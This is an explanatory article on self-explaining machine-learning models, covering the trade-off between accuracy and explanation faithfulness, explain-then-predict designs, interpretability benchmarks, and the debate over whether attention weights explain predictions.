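# The trade-off between explaining and predicting in models that generate their own explanations

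## What is a model that explains itself?

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model trained to output both a prediction and an explanation of that prediction. For example, it might read a film review, label it negative and mark the words that led to that label. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, traces the idea to research on expert systems in the 1980s.

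Neural networks made explanations more urgent. A network computes its answer from a very large set of learned numbers, called parameters, that don't directly show its reasons. It can also reach right answers for bad reasons. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes a dataset of pneumonia patients in which people with asthma died less often because hospitals had treated them faster and more attentively. A model that learned this pattern would rate asthma patients as low-risk when their real risk is higher. An explanation that mentioned asthma would let a doctor catch the mistake, provided it accurately described how the model reached its answer.

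If the same model makes predictions and explains them, training it for accuracy can make its explanations less true or harder to follow, and training it to explain better can reduce its accuracy.

### Explaining from outside and from within

The main alternative is to use a post-hoc method, which leaves a trained model unchanged and tries to explain from outside why it gave a particular answer. LIME, a widely used example, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output shifts, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The largest weights in the formula indicate which parts of the input mattered most.

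A self-explaining model has a predictive component, which aims for accuracy on the task, and an explanatory component, which produces or shapes the explanation. The two usually train together and adapt to each other, so adding the explanatory component can change the model's predictions, whereas a post-hoc method cannot. This does not always reduce accuracy. Camburu cites a sentiment classifier that lost no accuracy when its designers added a step that selects words, and a question-answering model that did better after learning from human explanations than after learning the task alone. Camburu suggests that a plain model with a post-hoc method may be preferable when accuracy drops a lot.

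### Four forms of explanation

A model might label this short review negative: "The acting is wooden and the story drags, but the photography is lovely." Its explanation could take several forms.

The explanation could consist of attention weights. Many networks compute a weighted average over input positions. The attention weights, which sum to one, set how much each position contributes to that average. The model might give "wooden" a weight of 0.4 and "drags" 0.3, and spread the remaining 0.3 over the other words.

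A model's explanation could be a snippet of its input, such as the words "acting is wooden" in a film review. One network, the selector, picks out the snippet, and a second network, the predictor, makes the prediction from those three words alone. The snippet is called a rationale, the part of the input that the model gives as its reason. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) requires a rationale to be short and sufficient for the prediction. The two networks learn together from the reviews' labels, which don't indicate which words to select.

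The explanation could be a set of named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of concepts that people have chosen, then computes the label from those scores. For film reviews, *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) used acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography. The review above would score badly on acting and storyline and well on cinematography. This form needs extra human work. Two master's students labelled the reviews for each concept, and a third expert settled their disagreements.

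The model could instead write out its reasons, such as "The reviewer likes the photography but faults the acting and the story." Some models learn to do this from large collections of human-written explanations.

### The training objective

Developers train a network by choosing a loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are, and adjusting the parameters in small steps to lower it. For a self-explaining model the loss often has two terms:

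total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) describes the classical objective for training a model with human-provided rationales, which includes a prediction loss and an explanation loss. The prediction loss compares the model's answer with the correct label. The explanation loss compares its explanation with a target, such as the words a human annotator marked.

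The number λ (lambda), which is zero or greater, sets how much the explanation loss counts relative to the prediction loss. When λ is 2, lowering the explanation loss by one unit improves the training objective as much as lowering the prediction loss by two. When λ is zero, the explanation loss has no influence on training. As λ grows, training can allow a larger increase in prediction loss for the same reduction in explanation loss.

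The same formula covers different designs. For a selector, the explanation term can be a penalty on long selections. For a concept bottleneck, it is the sum of the errors in the concept scores. According to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), as λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, with no pressure on its middle layer to match the named concepts. As λ grows without limit, the result is equivalent to learning the concepts first and then learning to predict from them. Attention weights are part of the architecture and often have no explanation term, in which case training shapes them only through the prediction loss.

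λ also has to correct for scale. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to write out why. Their explanation loss summed over every word of the explanation, so it was far larger than the loss on a single label. They multiplied the label loss by a number α and the explanation loss by 1 − α, which amounts to setting λ to (1 − α)/α. Of the nine values they tried, α = 0.6, or a λ of about 0.67, gave the best label accuracy on held-out data.

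They chose that setting by label accuracy alone, and a different criterion would have favoured a different model. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) replaced the first sentence with an image. It set α to zero, so that one network learned only to explain, and used a separate network to predict the labels. Human graders found 35 percent of the explanations relevant, a significant improvement, but label accuracy fell slightly.

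### How the prediction and the explanation connect

A model that explains itself takes an input x and produces a prediction y and an explanation z. The objective does not specify how y and z depend on each other.

A model can generate an explanation z from the input x, then make its prediction y from z alone. It can predict y from x first, then generate z from both x and y. Or it can produce both side by side, with x feeding shared layers from which one branch computes y and another computes z.

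Only explain-then-predict models force the prediction to pass through the explanation. Selectors and concept bottlenecks are built this way, and models that write out their reasons can be too. When a model predicts first, its explanation cannot have shaped the prediction.

Papers use the term "explain-then-predict" for different kinds of model. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) reserves it for models that predict from the explanation alone. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses it for models whose second step receives both the input and the explanation. A model that still has the input can make its prediction without using the explanation. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes out steps before its answer but still has access to the input, so the answer may not depend on the steps even though it comes after them.

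Side-by-side designs raise a similar doubt. Two research groups built networks that classify lung nodules (small growths) as cancerous or not and score each one on visual attributes such as sphericity and texture. Both groups presented the scores as an explanation of the diagnosis. Elton objected that the two outputs came from branches that shared only their early layers, and that neither group had shown any link between the scores and the diagnosis.

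Elton proposed two checks. The first uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each unit in the last shared layer, it multiplies the unit's mutual information with the diagnosis by its mutual information with a given attribute, then adds up the products. A high total means that the same units carry information about both, but it doesn't show that the attribute drives the diagnosis. The second check trains a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attribute scores. If that model is less accurate than the original, the original must be using information that the scores leave out.

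The e-SNLI experiments give a rough idea of how much accuracy a model loses when it must predict from its explanation alone. A model that gave no explanations reached 84.01 percent label accuracy. A model whose label classifier and explanation writer worked from shared features did almost as well, at 83.96 percent, but Camburu and colleagues judged only about 35 percent of its explanations correct in a small sample where the label was right. When the model had to explain first and predict from the explanation alone, accuracy fell to 81.59 percent and correct explanations rose to about 50 percent. Adding attention to the explanation writer raised these figures to 81.71 and 64 percent. The comparison is imperfect because Camburu and colleagues tuned the shared-features model for label accuracy and the explain-first models for the quality of their text.

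Their dataset also suited the strict wiring unusually well, because a network that saw only the human-written explanations recovered the label 96.83 percent of the time. Explanations often contain less information about the label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains both why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park" and why it contradicts "there is no person in the park", so a predictor that reads only this explanation cannot tell which label to give. The strict wiring also does not guarantee a true explanation, because z can carry the answer in a form that human readers do not notice.

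### Faithfulness, plausibility and ease of interpretation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often treat as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. A third quality, ease of interpretation, is how readily a person can understand and use the explanation.

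An experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues shows that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a coloured square in one corner. In the strongest version, the square matched the type of clothing in 95 percent of the training images. An ordinary network learned to rely on the square. An explanation that highlighted the square was therefore faithful, but implausible to anyone who expected the network to rely on the garment.

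They then trained the network with a combination of objectives that used the outline of the garment as the human rationale. The network came to rely more on the garment, and the explanations also shifted towards it. Yet the explanations did worse on a faithfulness test, which alters the parts of the image that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes accordingly. The researchers suggest that the explanations had shifted more than the network's behaviour. On this cautious interpretation of one test, the explanations became more plausible but less faithful.

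A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would misrepresent what the model had relied on.

These distinctions matter when choosing a target for the explanation loss. Annotators can mark the words they find important, but not the words that influenced the model; if people already understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. An explanation loss with human targets therefore rewards plausibility directly, and rewards faithfulness only when the words people find important happen to be the ones that influenced the model. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) similarly argues that the training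 of language models makes their explanations more convincing than informative.

Researchers test faithfulness by intervening, for instance by deleting the words an explanation highlights and checking whether the prediction changes. Every such test measures faithfulness only indirectly, and Sun found that training a language model to do better on one test of its written reasoning did not consistently improve its results on others. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so they ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs.

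### Interpretability and completeness

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, draw a related distinction between interpretable and complete explanations. In their terms, an explanation is interpretable if it describes a system simply enough for a person to understand, in words that mean something to that person. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and more complete the more situations it lets someone anticipate. Completeness therefore requires coverage as well as accuracy. For example, "The word 'wooden' counted against this film" might accurately describe one decision but give little help in predicting what the system will decide about the next review.

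Printing every parameter and operation of a neural network always gives a complete explanation of it. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations for a single image, which no one could use. At the other extreme, a single highlighted word takes a second to grasp but does little to help a reader predict the model's behavior.

Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging a method along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness, not at a single point. LIME allows something close to this, because one can add features to its linear formula and measure how much better it matches the original model each time. Gilpin and colleagues also consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits the user cannot understand.

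Their curve assumes the system stays the same while its description gets longer or shorter. With joint training, moving along the curve can change the system, and therefore the accuracy.

Gilpin and colleagues use the term "explanation-producing" for networks designed to make their own workings easier to explain. These include networks with attention, networks that generate explanations in words, and networks with disentangled representations, in which each internal dimension stands for one meaningful factor, such as an object's size. Such systems are hard to evaluate because the same network produces both the decision and the explanation. A strange explanation may mean that the network decided badly or that it described a good decision badly. The network may also give a sensible explanation for a decision it made using a bad rule.

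### Where self-explaining models fit

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) sorts interpretability research into two established approaches, intrinsic and post-hoc, and three emerging ones. Each approach rests on beliefs about where faithful explanations come from and how capable the model can remain.

| Approach | Source of the explanation | Belief about performance |
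|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The architecture, whose constraints double as the explanation | Can equal a black-box model |
| Post-hoc | A separate method, after training | Black-box models apply more widely than intrinsic ones |
| Learn-to-faithfully-explain | An explanation method or second network, with a predictor trained to respect its output | Need not suffer |
| Faithfulness-measurable | A search for the explanation that scores best on a faithfulness test the model supports by design | Need not suffer |
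| Self-explaining | The model's own output | Explaining does not harm ordinary predictions |

Madsen and colleagues use "self-explaining" narrowly, for models such as chatbots that produce the explanation as part of their output. Camburu uses it more broadly, for any model with a built-in part for explaining. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) even includes decision trees. Under the broader usage, self-explaining models fall in several rows of the table. Attention belongs to the intrinsic approach, and concept bottlenecks fit its definition. Selectors trained with predictors belong under learn-to-faithfully-explain, and written reasons belong under self-explaining.

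Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, and Madsen and colleagues apply the same caution to the newer approaches. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues knew of no method that made a model's own written explanations faithful. They also say that built-in explanations need not reduce accuracy in practice, and they question the common view that people choose post-hoc methods to avoid that loss. They attribute the choice to companies preferring off-the-shelf, general-purpose models and thinking about explanations later.

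## Why would explaining pull against predicting?

A model's explanatory component can conflict with its predictive one for three separate reasons. Limiting the form of the explanation restricts what the model can compute. A model that must predict from its explanation does better on the task if it puts extra information into that explanation. And training a model to imitate human explanations does not make its explanations reflect its own computation.

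### Fewer functions to choose from

Training searches a large set of functions for one that makes few errors on the training data. A demand for interpretability removes some of the candidates. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, model the demand in exactly this way. They start with all the classifiers a learner could choose, such as every possible decision tree, and keep the subset that people judge interpretable, such as the small trees. Since every interpretable classifier also belongs to the full set,

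lowest training error among all classifiers ≤ lowest training error among interpretable classifiers

Restricting the choice to interpretable classifiers cannot reduce the lowest achievable training error. That error stays the same if one of the best classifiers is interpretable, and otherwise it rises. Adding an explanation term to the loss has a similar effect, because the trained function cannot have a lower prediction loss than the best function for prediction alone.

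Accuracy on new examples can still improve. Dziugaite and colleagues split a classifier's error on new data into two parts:

error on new data = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the set. Estimation error is the extra error from learning on a finite sample, whose noise can lead the learner to pick a worse classifier. A smaller set can't reduce approximation error, but it can reduce estimation error by offering fewer ways to fit noise. Suppose the best of all classifiers would get 5 percent of new cases wrong, but training on a small sample finds one that gets 15 percent wrong. If the best interpretable classifier would get 8 percent wrong, and training on the same sample with only interpretable classifiers finds one that gets 11 percent wrong, the interpretable model's error rate is four percentage points lower.

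Whether restricting the set of classifiers lowers accuracy depends on the amount of data. For a learner that minimises training error, a standard upper limit on the estimation error is roughly proportional to the square root of d/m, where m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the set of classifiers can label in every possible way. When m is far larger than d, the full set already has little estimation error, so restricting it gains almost nothing and any rise in approximation error lowers accuracy. With less data, the restriction may reduce estimation error by more than it raises approximation error.

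This analysis assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. *Psychological AI* argues for simple models when that assumption fails. It cites a review of 97 forecasting studies in which complexity increased forecast error by 27 percent on average, and suggests that simple models do best on problems that change over time.

A good interpretable classifier may also exist but be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. No efficient algorithm can learn these rules in that form unless RP equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An efficient algorithm does exist if it can instead output one very long list of conditions, each combining three simpler ones with "or". The long list can express every rule that the short form can, but few people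 could follow it. In practice, too, interpretable models can be slow to find. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, and those that explicitly optimised for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train.

### A worked example with two bits

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The explanation consists of some of the bits, and the predictor receives only those. We call the selection honest if the choice of which bits to show does not depend on their values.

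If the explanation shows that X₁ is 0, then Y equals X₂, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it shows that X₁ is 1, Y is the opposite of X₂, and the odds are again even. One honest bit therefore allows only 50 percent accuracy, while both bits allow 100 percent.

| Bits shown | Best accuracy | Error + λ × size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 + λ |
| 2 | 100% | 2λ |

In the two-bit task, accuracy stays at 50 percent as the explanation grows from zero bits to one, then jumps to 100 percent at two. The last column adds a penalty for length, as *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) does for models made of logical rules. Showing both bits gives the lowest total when λ is below 0.25, and showing nothing does when λ is above it. No positive λ favours a one-bit explanation, so a slight increase in λ can cut accuracy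 from 100 percent to 50.

A model could also show both bits on a random half of the inputs and neither on the rest. Its explanations would average one bit, and its accuracy would be 75 percent. As the share of inputs with both bits shown rises from zero to all, accuracy rises linearly from 50 to 100 percent, though each explanation still shows either both bits or neither.

The curve has a different shape for other tasks. If Y were a copy of X₁, one bit would be enough for full accuracy. If Y were the majority value of three fair bits, the best accuracy would be 50 percent with no bits, 75 percent with one or two, and 100 percent with all three. A film review with several damning words is closer to the copy than to the exclusive-or, since any one of those words is enough to predict the verdict.

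Restricting a model's form can reduce its accuracy even when the explanation shows every input. On a two-bit exclusive-or task, a model that gives each bit its own score and compares the total with a threshold can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 percent. Exclusive-or tasks are therefore a useful stress test for interpretable models, and *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) includes them among its 16 synthetic tests.

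### Hidden information in the explanation

The 50 percent limit applies only to honest selection. A selector that reads both bits first can encode Y in its choice of which bit to show.

When the predictor receives only the explanation Z, its lowest possible average loss, under the standard classification loss, is H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. In the two-bit task, that uncertainty is one bit if Z honestly shows only X₁ and zero if Z shows both bits. Making Z more informative about Y allows a lower loss, whether or not a human reader could notice the added information, so joint training adjusts the explanatory component in that direction.

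In encoding, the selector's choice of features can carry the extra information about the answer, while in leakage a concept's predicted value can carry it, for instance when a model scores "acting" at 0.31 for one label and 0.32 for another. Short or simple explanations make this more likely, because once their openly stated content runs out, only hidden content can reduce the loss further. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that jointly trained explanation models often learn to encode the prediction, which makes the explanation model another part of the black box.

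High accuracy alone does not show that a design has avoided the trade-off. A restriction may lower the accuracy of a model that explains faithfully, and encoding can recover that accuracy by making the explanations less faithful. If a model scored 100 percent on the two-bit task while showing one bit, it would have to be encoding. On real tasks, nobody knows the highest score that faithful explanations would allow, so encoding is harder to detect.

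### Imitating human explanations

When the target is a human explanation, neither term of the loss measures whether the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. A model made of two unconnected networks, one trained to label and the other to imitate annotators, could do perfectly on both terms even though its explanations were unrelated to how it made its predictions. Elton raised a milder version of this concern about the lung-nodule networks.

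Training a model to imitate human explanations can raise or lower its accuracy. In the two-network model, λ would not affect accuracy. In a shared network, explaining and predicting compete for the same parameters, but human explanations can also direct the network towards useful features. The main danger of imitation is that the explanations may not reflect how the model makes its predictions. Forcing the prediction to pass through the explanation would reconnect the two, but it would also bring back the other two pressures.

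### Is the trade-off a myth?

Most of the published dispute concerns the first pressure, whether making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA published a chart that showed more accurate methods as less explainable. Rudin objects that the chart had no units on its axes and no data behind it, and says it is a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data, such as tables with meaningful columns like age or number of past arrests. Rudin writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data once it has been carefully prepared.

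Interpretable models sometimes predict as well as black boxes. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting rearrest that uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, interpretable models did as well as black boxes. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and significantly improve its predictions.

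COMPAS is a weak benchmark for the argument because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks it might count as interpretable if its formula were public. The electrical grid is a better case because interpretability raised accuracy there in a way that a comparison on fixed data would not show.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. Many different models are often about equally accurate on a finite dataset, and researchers call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. Rudin suspects that such sets are common. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off still arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. In the two-bit task, that happens if an interpretable model may use only one bit, but not if it may use two. Whether there is a trade-off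 therefore depends partly on how strictly people define interpretability, and Rudin leaves the definition to each field.

Elton agrees that nobody had supported the trade-off with rigorous analysis, but replies that deep networks lead in many domains, including computer vision. Even heavily compressed models that do well on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, need at least 100,000 adjustable numbers. Attempts to turn image or language networks into simpler models of equal accuracy typically fail. Elton's explanation is that deep networks interpolate between huge numbers of examples rather than extract a few general rules, so no short description can capture what they do.

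This reply assumes that an interpretable model must be simple throughout. Rudin's counterexample in vision, which uses a looser standard, is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. But the layers that compute the similarities are still a black box, and Madsen and colleagues object to "intrinsic" models for this reason. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) likewise reports a language model that matches standard ones on chess and language tasks, and describes its internal workings as more interpretable. That is a more modest result than a model a person could follow from start to finish.

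Elton also treats the success of deep networks as evidence of what is possible, but that success may partly reflect where researchers have put their effort. *Stop comparing spells* argues that the apparent trade-off often comes from too little investment in interpretable methods, but it takes the opposing case seriously. It gives a hypothetical example in which a five-variable model catches 75 percent of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque model with hundreds of variables catches 85 percent, a difference that could save lives.

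The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues implies that both sides can be right about different problems. Restricting the choice to interpretable classifiers reduces accuracy only when it raises approximation error by more than it lowers estimation error, which depends on the task and the amount of data. But their model leaves out much of what matters for self-explaining models. It assumes that each classifier is either interpretable or not, that everyone agrees on which ones are, and that this doesn't depend on the training sample. It doesn't cover explanations of individual predictions or include a term for faithfulness.

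### Three goals at once

*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off among faithfulness, understandability and performance. It argues that post-hoc methods give up some faithfulness, automatically chosen sets of features can be hard to understand, and decision trees limit performance.

The exclusive-or task shows why accuracy, faithfulness and brevity all matter. A model can show one bit and use only that bit, which loses accuracy. It can show one bit but use both, which loses faithfulness. Or it can show both, which makes the explanation longer. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) describes the same choice for models that predict from similar training examples. Such a model might use 100 examples and show all of them, use 100 and show five, or use five and show five. In the paper's experiments, classifiers of this kind built on language models' internal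 features were mostly about as accurate as the original networks.

Swamy and colleagues tried to meet all three goals with a predictor and a selector that picks a few input features for each case. This design matched or beat an ordinary network on seven of the eight datasets tested. On the other, a breast cancer dataset, accuracy fell from 89.70 to 78.19 percent, probably because the diagnosis depends on many features at once. A second design, which switched whole groups of related features on or off, reached 94.85 percent on the same data. The loss of accuracy therefore depended on both the task and the form of the explanation.

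Swamy and colleagues also asked 56 teachers to rate explanations of predictions about four students. The teachers gave the feature-selecting design 3.78 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.38 and 3.20 for two other interpretable designs. The researchers caution that presentation may have influenced these ratings, since they had to heavily rework the other designs' explanations. They also assume that an explanation is guaranteed to be faithful if the prediction uses only the selected features. This does guarantee which features reached the predictor, but the selector reads the whole input, so its choice of features could still encode the answer.

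### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

In recent tests on tabular data, interpretable models mostly lose little or no accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven generalized additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets. A generalized additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, and a person can inspect each curve. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data, though interpretable models could still be less accurate on particular datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier study of 16 drug-research tasks in which the main transparent model trailed the best black box in accuracy by less than 5 percent on average.

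The apparent size of the trade-off depends on which model the interpretable one is compared with. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched or outperformed an ordinary one on six of seven datasets. But XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, outperformed the interpretable network on six of the seven. The gap was usually small, but on one dataset XGBoost scored 0.942 and the interpretable network 0.878 on a scale from 0 to 1.

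The strongest current rivals are tabular foundation models, large pretrained networks that can predict on a new table without further training. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the final layer of such a network with a visible weighted average of training labels and reported no loss of performance on 55 datasets. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) later tested versions of that method on 181 datasets from the same collection and found that they scored 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points below a leading foundation model.

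Eisenberg and colleagues' method uses a foundation model to find training rows similar to the case at hand, then predicts with a linear formula adjusted to those rows. Over 386 evaluations, it trailed the leading foundation model by 1.1 points on average and beat CatBoost, a strong tree-based method, in 266. Each evaluation used at most 1,600 training rows. Small samples can favour restricted models, so the gap with the leading foundation model might be wider on larger tables.

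They also measured a trade-off in their own design. On ten datasets, a single linear formula for all cases was 76.13 percent accurate, and adjusting it to similar rows raised accuracy to 89.90 percent. But the explanations scored worse on two tests. The first removes features in the order the explanation ranks them and measures how steadily the model's confidence falls. That score dropped from 0.610 to 0.530. The second measures how well a separate classifier can reproduce the model's predictions from the selected features alone, and agreement dropped from 95.4 to 88.8 percent. The formula also leaves out how the foundation model chose the similar rows, so a feature with a weight of zero can still change the prediction.

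## Do attention weights show what the model relied on?

Attention weights appear in far more models than the weights in Eisenberg and colleagues' formula, but they too can leave out what happened at an earlier step. Designers add attention to make a network more accurate, and it also produces a set of weights for every prediction, which anyone can draw as a heatmap over the words. Many papers have presented such heatmaps as showing which words mattered.

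### How attention works

Suppose a classifier reads the three words "acting is wooden". It goes through five steps.

1. An encoder turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The three hidden states are h₁, h₂ and h₃.
2. A small set of learned parameters gives each hidden state a score, say 1, 0 and 2.
3. The softmax function raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This gives the attention weights 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.
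4. The network adds up the hidden states in those proportions: c = 0.24h₁ + 0.09h₂ + 0.67h₃.
5. A final layer computes the label from c alone.

There are two common ways to compute the scores. Additive attention passes each hidden state through a small network. Scaled dot-product attention takes the dot product of each hidden state and a query vector, then divides by the square root of the vector's number of dimensions. In question answering, the query comes from the question, so the same passage gets different weights for different questions.

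The weights apply to hidden states, but a heatmap assigns them to words. How much this matters depends on the encoder. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM in each direction and joins the results, so the hidden state at "wooden" can contain information about every other word. An averaging encoder computes each hidden state only from its own word.

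### Why the weights can mean nothing

Take the two-word text "not good", with a weight of α on "not" and 1 − α on "good". The final layer receives

c = αh₁ + (1 − α)h₂

If the encoder mixes the context so thoroughly that both hidden states equal the same vector h, then their weighted average c equals h whatever the attention weights α are. A heatmap could show 95 percent of the weight on "not" or 95 percent on "good", and the prediction would be the same. When the hidden states differ, moving an amount Δ of weight from one word to the other changes c by Δ times the difference between them, so the weights matter less when the hidden states are more alike.

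Different weights can also give the same prediction when the hidden states are far apart. With two classes, the final layer usually reduces c to a single number, the weighted average of one number per hidden state. If the numbers for a three-word text are 3, 1 and −1, putting all the weight on the middle word gives 1, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. Longer texts allow many more such combinations.

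Ordinary LSTMs come close to the two-word case. Their hidden states often point in nearly the same direction, so shuffled attention weights tend to produce similar predictions, according to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) proposes two remedies. One subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the average direction of the earlier ones. The other adds a penalty to the loss when hidden states are alike, which is an explanation term of the kind that λ controls. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports that with this penalty, erasing the high-attention parts of the input flipped decisions more easily than with ordinary attention.

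### The case against attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common assumption that attention heatmaps show which words a model relied on. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They trained BiLSTM models with attention on seven two-way classification tasks: the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and of whole film reviews (IMDB), tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts on hockey or baseball, news on business or world affairs, and two diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models to answer questions about CNN articles and the short artificial stories in the bAbI dataset, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

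They measured each word's importance by its gradient and by leave-one-out. The gradient is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They then used Kendall's τ to compare each ranking of the words with the ranking by attention. It is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The table gives average correlations, as a range where the two classes differed.

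| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The next experiment kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. In many cases the output barely changed, even when the original weights had concentrated on a few words. For one negative review, the heatmap highlighted "waste" and the model's output was 0.01, where 0 means certainly negative. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of 0.006.

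Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference in weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most about 0.69. For many texts, they found weights near that maximum. For the review above, the new weights moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

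Records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling their attention weights changed the predictions a great deal, and alternative weights were hard to find. The researchers suggest that a few words in these records indicate the disease almost on their own, so the prediction drops when attention moves away from them.

### What the two encoders show about the trade-off

Attention agreed much better with the gradient when the encoder was a simple average. Part of this improvement comes from how the gradient is calculated. In an averaging model with fixed weights, the gradient for a word equals its attention weight multiplied by the classifier's sensitivity to that word's hidden state, so the two rankings are bound to be related. But agreement with leave-one-out importance also rose, by about 0.375 on average, and that measure does not hold the weights fixed.

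The averaging models performed about as well as the BiLSTMs on classification, so a designer could have had more informative weights for those tasks with little or no loss of accuracy. The averaging models did much worse on question answering.

This is likely because the answer depends on how words relate to each other. Suppose a story says that John went to the garden and Sandra went to the office, and the question is where Sandra is. An averaging encoder's hidden states for "garden" and "office" contain no information about who went there. A BiLSTM can include information about "Sandra" in the hidden state for "office". This helps the model find the answer, but it also means that a weight on "office" is partly a weight on "Sandra".

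This is evidence of a trade-off on tasks that need context, but it is indirect. The two encoders differ in more than how much they mix words, and agreement with gradients is not the same as faithfulness. Jain and Wallace say that gradients are not ground truth and that irrelevant words may add noise to the rankings. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes later work that found little correlation among a range of importance measures. Disagreement between two measures cannot by itself show which one is wrong. Still, on every task except SNLI, gradients and leave-one-out importance agreed considerably better with each other than with the BiLSTM's attention, which noise alone would not explain.

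### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned alongside all the others. Jain and Wallace had overwritten those weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. The search also had enormous freedom, because the model reduces the hidden states of a whole review, which averages 179 tokens in the IMDB data, to a single number. On this view, attention provides one possible explanation, and the existence of others doesn't make it false.

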